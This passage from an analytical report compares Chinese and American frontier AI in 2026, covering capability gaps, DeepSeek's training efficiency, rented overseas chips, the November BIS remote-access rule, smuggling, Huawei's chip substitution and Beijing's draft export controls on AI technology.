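| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking only | 4 to 7 |
| Mowshowitz, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | At least 4, probably 6 |

These agree fairly well, considering how different the methods are. Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American.

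Others thought Kimi K3 had ended the American lead. It beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at designing web pages and other visible parts of software, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* But Kimi K3 was weaker on skills that matter more to governments. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking.

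The gap is more usefully measured in months than in percentages, which depend heavily on the test. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's June estimate of 6 per cent, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported around 3 per cent in October. By early December the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, 28 per cent below Claude Fable 5.2's score of 65.

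A change in the test helps explain why China's models seemed to get nine times worse in two months. Artificial Analysis had rewritten its index at the end of October, adding harder reasoning, real software engineering and more questions that developers could not have seen. The Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026) points out in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* that the same Kimi model had ranked fourth in the world on the old version. Qi thinks the new test is fairer because it measures long, difficult work. If so, the older tests overstated how good Chinese models were, and part of the American lead that seemed to open in the autumn already existed.

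The difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays constant. Mowshowitz said in July that "the months are denser now", meaning that models improve more in each one. A rival six months behind in 2026 may therefore be further behind in ability than one that was nine months behind in 2024.

### Doing more with fewer chips

Chinese developers have stayed this close with far less computing power than their American competitors, and distillation explains only part of their success. The best-documented example of their own engineering is DeepSeek V3, described in a 2024 technical report. The model's 671 billion parameters are divided among many small "expert" networks, and each token passes through only a few of them, so the model uses about 37 billion parameters per token.

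DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, assuming the usual six per token for each parameter in use. A conventional model of the same size would have needed about 18 times as many. DeepSeek also used less precise numbers for much of the arithmetic to speed it up, and rewrote its software to work around the slow connections in the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 made to comply with American export rules. The final run took 2.8 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at $2 an hour. That figure excludes the price of buying the chips and, as DeepSeek noted, the cost of earlier research and failed experiments.

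The models are also cheaper to use. Axios reported that Kimi K3 cost 40 per cent less than Claude Opus 4.8 and ranked above it in one comparison of written answers.

This kind of efficiency lowers the number of chips a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. It does not give China a lasting advantage over the United States, because American labs can read the same papers and apply the methods to many more chips.

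### Open models spread the gains at home

Many Chinese companies publish their model weights. The German broadcaster DW describes this as a response to the chip controls. It says the companies are short of the best hardware, so they focus on open models built on "good enough" technology. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open models, Chinese or not, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months.

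Publishing model weights saves computing power across China because other companies can build on one company's base model instead of each training their own from scratch. It can also spread skills copied from an American model, so one successful distillation campaign can improve the products of companies that never queried Claude.

It also makes the country less dependent on any one developer. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American labs with a changing group of dozens of capable Chinese ones. If an American measure cripples Moonshot, a competitor can continue with the weights Moonshot has already released. But a measure that limits the chip supply affects all the Chinese labs at once.

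### Chips rented abroad

American law long barred Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best chips but did much less to stop them from renting them abroad. The Business Times, citing The New York Times, reported that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises a report by The Information that Nvidia chips overseas were crucial to the development of Kimi K3. One of the best Chinese models therefore depended on American hardware, which the usual comparisons between the two countries' models do not show.

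The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says its rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 will stop companies from using remote access to get round the existing controls. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides Chinese companies with "significant" computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 15,832 units, so the threshold is about 758 H100s, counting linked data centres as one.

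How much can a company do with 758 chips? At the rate assumed earlier for distillation, 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for each chip, they could carry out these jobs:

| Job | Operations | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a student model on 1.2 million long answers | 5.7 × 10²² | About 2 days |
| A training run the size of DeepSeek V3's | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | About 4 months |
| A training run 30 times larger | 10²⁶ | More than 10 years |

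The rule therefore makes it much harder for a company to build a new base model from scratch, but does almost nothing to stop it training on answers it has already collected. Restricting large training runs makes distillation more valuable, and Reuters' review of Chinese documents, carried by AsiaOne, likewise describes distillation as a way to offset the chip controls. American safeguards against distillation partly block that workaround, while the chip controls limit a company's ability to train its own base model instead.

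Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to people who spoke to Reuters for the story in The Business Times. That would put Kimi K4 in the middle of 2027. Slower releases would also widen the average gap with American models. A model that is four months behind at release is ten months behind when its successor arrives six months later, which averages to seven months. With a year between releases, the average rises to ten months even if every new model is still only four months behind at release. Smaller updates such as Kimi K3.1 Pro would limit this increase, as would releases from other companies at different times. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a gap of up to nine months for Chinese models generally.

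These are expectations. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, and some may get one. The industry seems so far to be taking the rule seriously. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres have been looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. It also reports that the hourly rental price of a B300 fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 within weeks, though this 7 per cent fall could have other causes.

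The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because someone there might pass them on.

### Stockpiles and smuggling

Huawei's dependence on foreign parts is the clearest example of how Chinese companies have got round the controls. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought about $500 million of processor wafers from TSMC in 2024 through a shell company. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, found processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea. Chinese companies had also legally bought about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory in the months before controls on it took effect.

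Estimates of later smuggling are much less reliable. Epoch AI looked at two distributors of Samsung memory that people in the industry suspect of smuggling, and counted any unusual rise in their monthly revenue as sales of smuggled goods. It calls the result highly speculative, and revenue can also rise for legitimate reasons, particularly during a worldwide memory shortage.

China would have to smuggle in enormous amounts of hardware to change its overall position. In one of Epoch AI's scenarios, Huawei smuggles ten times as much memory in 2028 as Chinese factories can supply to it, at a cost of more than $40 billion, and its output is still only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. Smuggling cannot equip a whole country, but it can keep particular projects supplied, and the national total is irrelevant to a company that needs 10,000 good chips.

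### What drove China to substitute?

The security of American AI labs had almost nothing to do with the push for Chinese chips. Beijing published a national plan for AI in 2017, and Huawei released the first version of CANN, its AI chip software, in 2018. The United States began its broad controls on advanced chips in October 2022 and has added to them since, which made a long-term ambition urgent. According to Park's *The Great Decoupling*, Nvidia had 39 per cent of the Chinese AI chip market in 2024, and the brokerage Bernstein projects 8 per cent for 2026. That decline gives Huawei an opportunity regardless of how well OpenAI guards its weights.

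For models, slightly more of the change may come from the labs, though more from their sales policies than from their security. In July 2024 OpenAI cut off developers in China from its models, and Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu immediately offered to move them to Chinese ones. This substitution was a response to a lab's decision, but it involved customers who wanted a working product, so it is weak evidence of how Chinese labs develop models.

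Hardening is most likely to have a real effect through the safeguards against distillation. Qi argues that American companies are now trying to limit the spread of their models' abilities, which forces competitors that trail them to rely more on their own models, computing power, data and training methods. So far the only evidence for this is the late arrival of GLM-5.5, which Reuters' source blamed only partly on the safeguards. Anthropic announced its new defences in October and the rule on overseas chips followed five weeks later, so if Chinese labs slow down or change their methods in 2027, it will be very hard to tell which was responsible.

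There is no sign that guarding model weights, the part of hardening that RAND's security levels first addressed, has caused any substitution. The November rule even removed an export-law category for model weights, left over from a January 2025 regulation that the Trump administration had declined to enforce.

### Will the controls create a competitor?

One view is that the controls will make the United States lose its hold on the Chinese market and eventually on others. They shield Huawei from competition with Nvidia's better chips, so Chinese customers must buy Huawei's chips and help to improve them. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, reports that Huawei and Cambricon are set to dominate sales of AI servers in China. Huawei's Eric Xu says its Ascend chips already outsell Nvidia's there, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Tom's Hardware's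 *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports that some analysts expect Chinese chips to take 90 per cent of the market. Huawei has also begun to look abroad. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) mentions Malaysia and Egypt as possible markets and says that the next Ascend chip will go on sale in 2027.

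Market share is a poor guide to whether China has enough chips, though. If Chinese buyers want five million chips and can get only one million, Huawei could supply 90 per cent of the chips sold and most of the demand would still be unmet.

The better argument for this view concerns the 2030s. Since SMIC cannot print smaller transistors, Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits on top of each other, a technique it calls LogicFolding. China is strong in chip packaging, and American controls do not cover many of the machines that bond the layers. Huawei is testing the technique on phone chips, where it reports a 54 per cent increase in density, and expects to use it in an AI chip in 2030.

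Large chips are much harder to stack than small ones. Epoch AI assumes that 70 per cent of 137-square-millimetre phone chips have no faults. At the same defect rate, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre chips would work (0.7^(800/137) ≈ 0.12). A stack needs two good layers, so about half of the phone stacks would work, compared with between 1 and 2 per cent of the large ones. Huawei could use smaller pieces or reduce the defects, but Nvidia also plans to stack its circuits in 2028, using denser transistors.

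The opposing view is that the shortage of computing power will keep the gap open or widen it. Epoch AI expects the difference between Nvidia's and Huawei's best chips to grow from about 7 times on paper to 17.5 times in 2027. In its most optimistic case for Chinese memory, Huawei would produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, only 12 to 18 per cent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. Qi adds that the shortage may matter more than it used to, because American labs increasingly use their own models to develop the next ones, and a lab with more chips can run more of these artificial researchers. If each model speeds up the development of the next, a lead in computing power also becomes a lead in algorithms, and efficiency was the one area in which Chinese labs had been catching up.

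The evidence favours the second view up to 2030, at least for chips. CFR and Epoch AI agree on the size of the shortfall despite differing on details, and Huawei would still be far behind even if their assumptions contained large errors. Nobody has a good basis for forecasting beyond 2030.

The two views also differ on what counts as success. Production equal to 12 million H100s would be about 14 times what Huawei makes now, and enough to run very capable models across the Chinese economy even if the United States had several times more. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese industrial policy, told Congress in April that Beijing's policymakers want to spread AI through the economy and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. If he is right, that much production may be all they need.

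A similar argument can be made about models. The Shanghai researchers who copied OpenAI's o1 warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original research and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. An American lab that blocks distillation may therefore slow its Chinese competitors now but make them more inventive later. This is plausible, but there is very little evidence for it so far.

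### Beijing's own export controls

China now proposes to restrict exports of some of its own AI technology in turn. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry published a draft list of 23 technologies, including some for models, AI agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The restrictions would cover deploying listed models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through papers or open-source releases would be exempt. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

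The draft suggests that Beijing believes Chinese companies have methods worth protecting, which is hard to reconcile with the American agencies' claim that distillation is the core of those companies' work. Beijing may equally intend to use the draft in bargaining. A strict version would also fit poorly with the open releases that have spread Chinese models widely. Past releases are exempt, but open-source exports are promised only simpler licensing. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.
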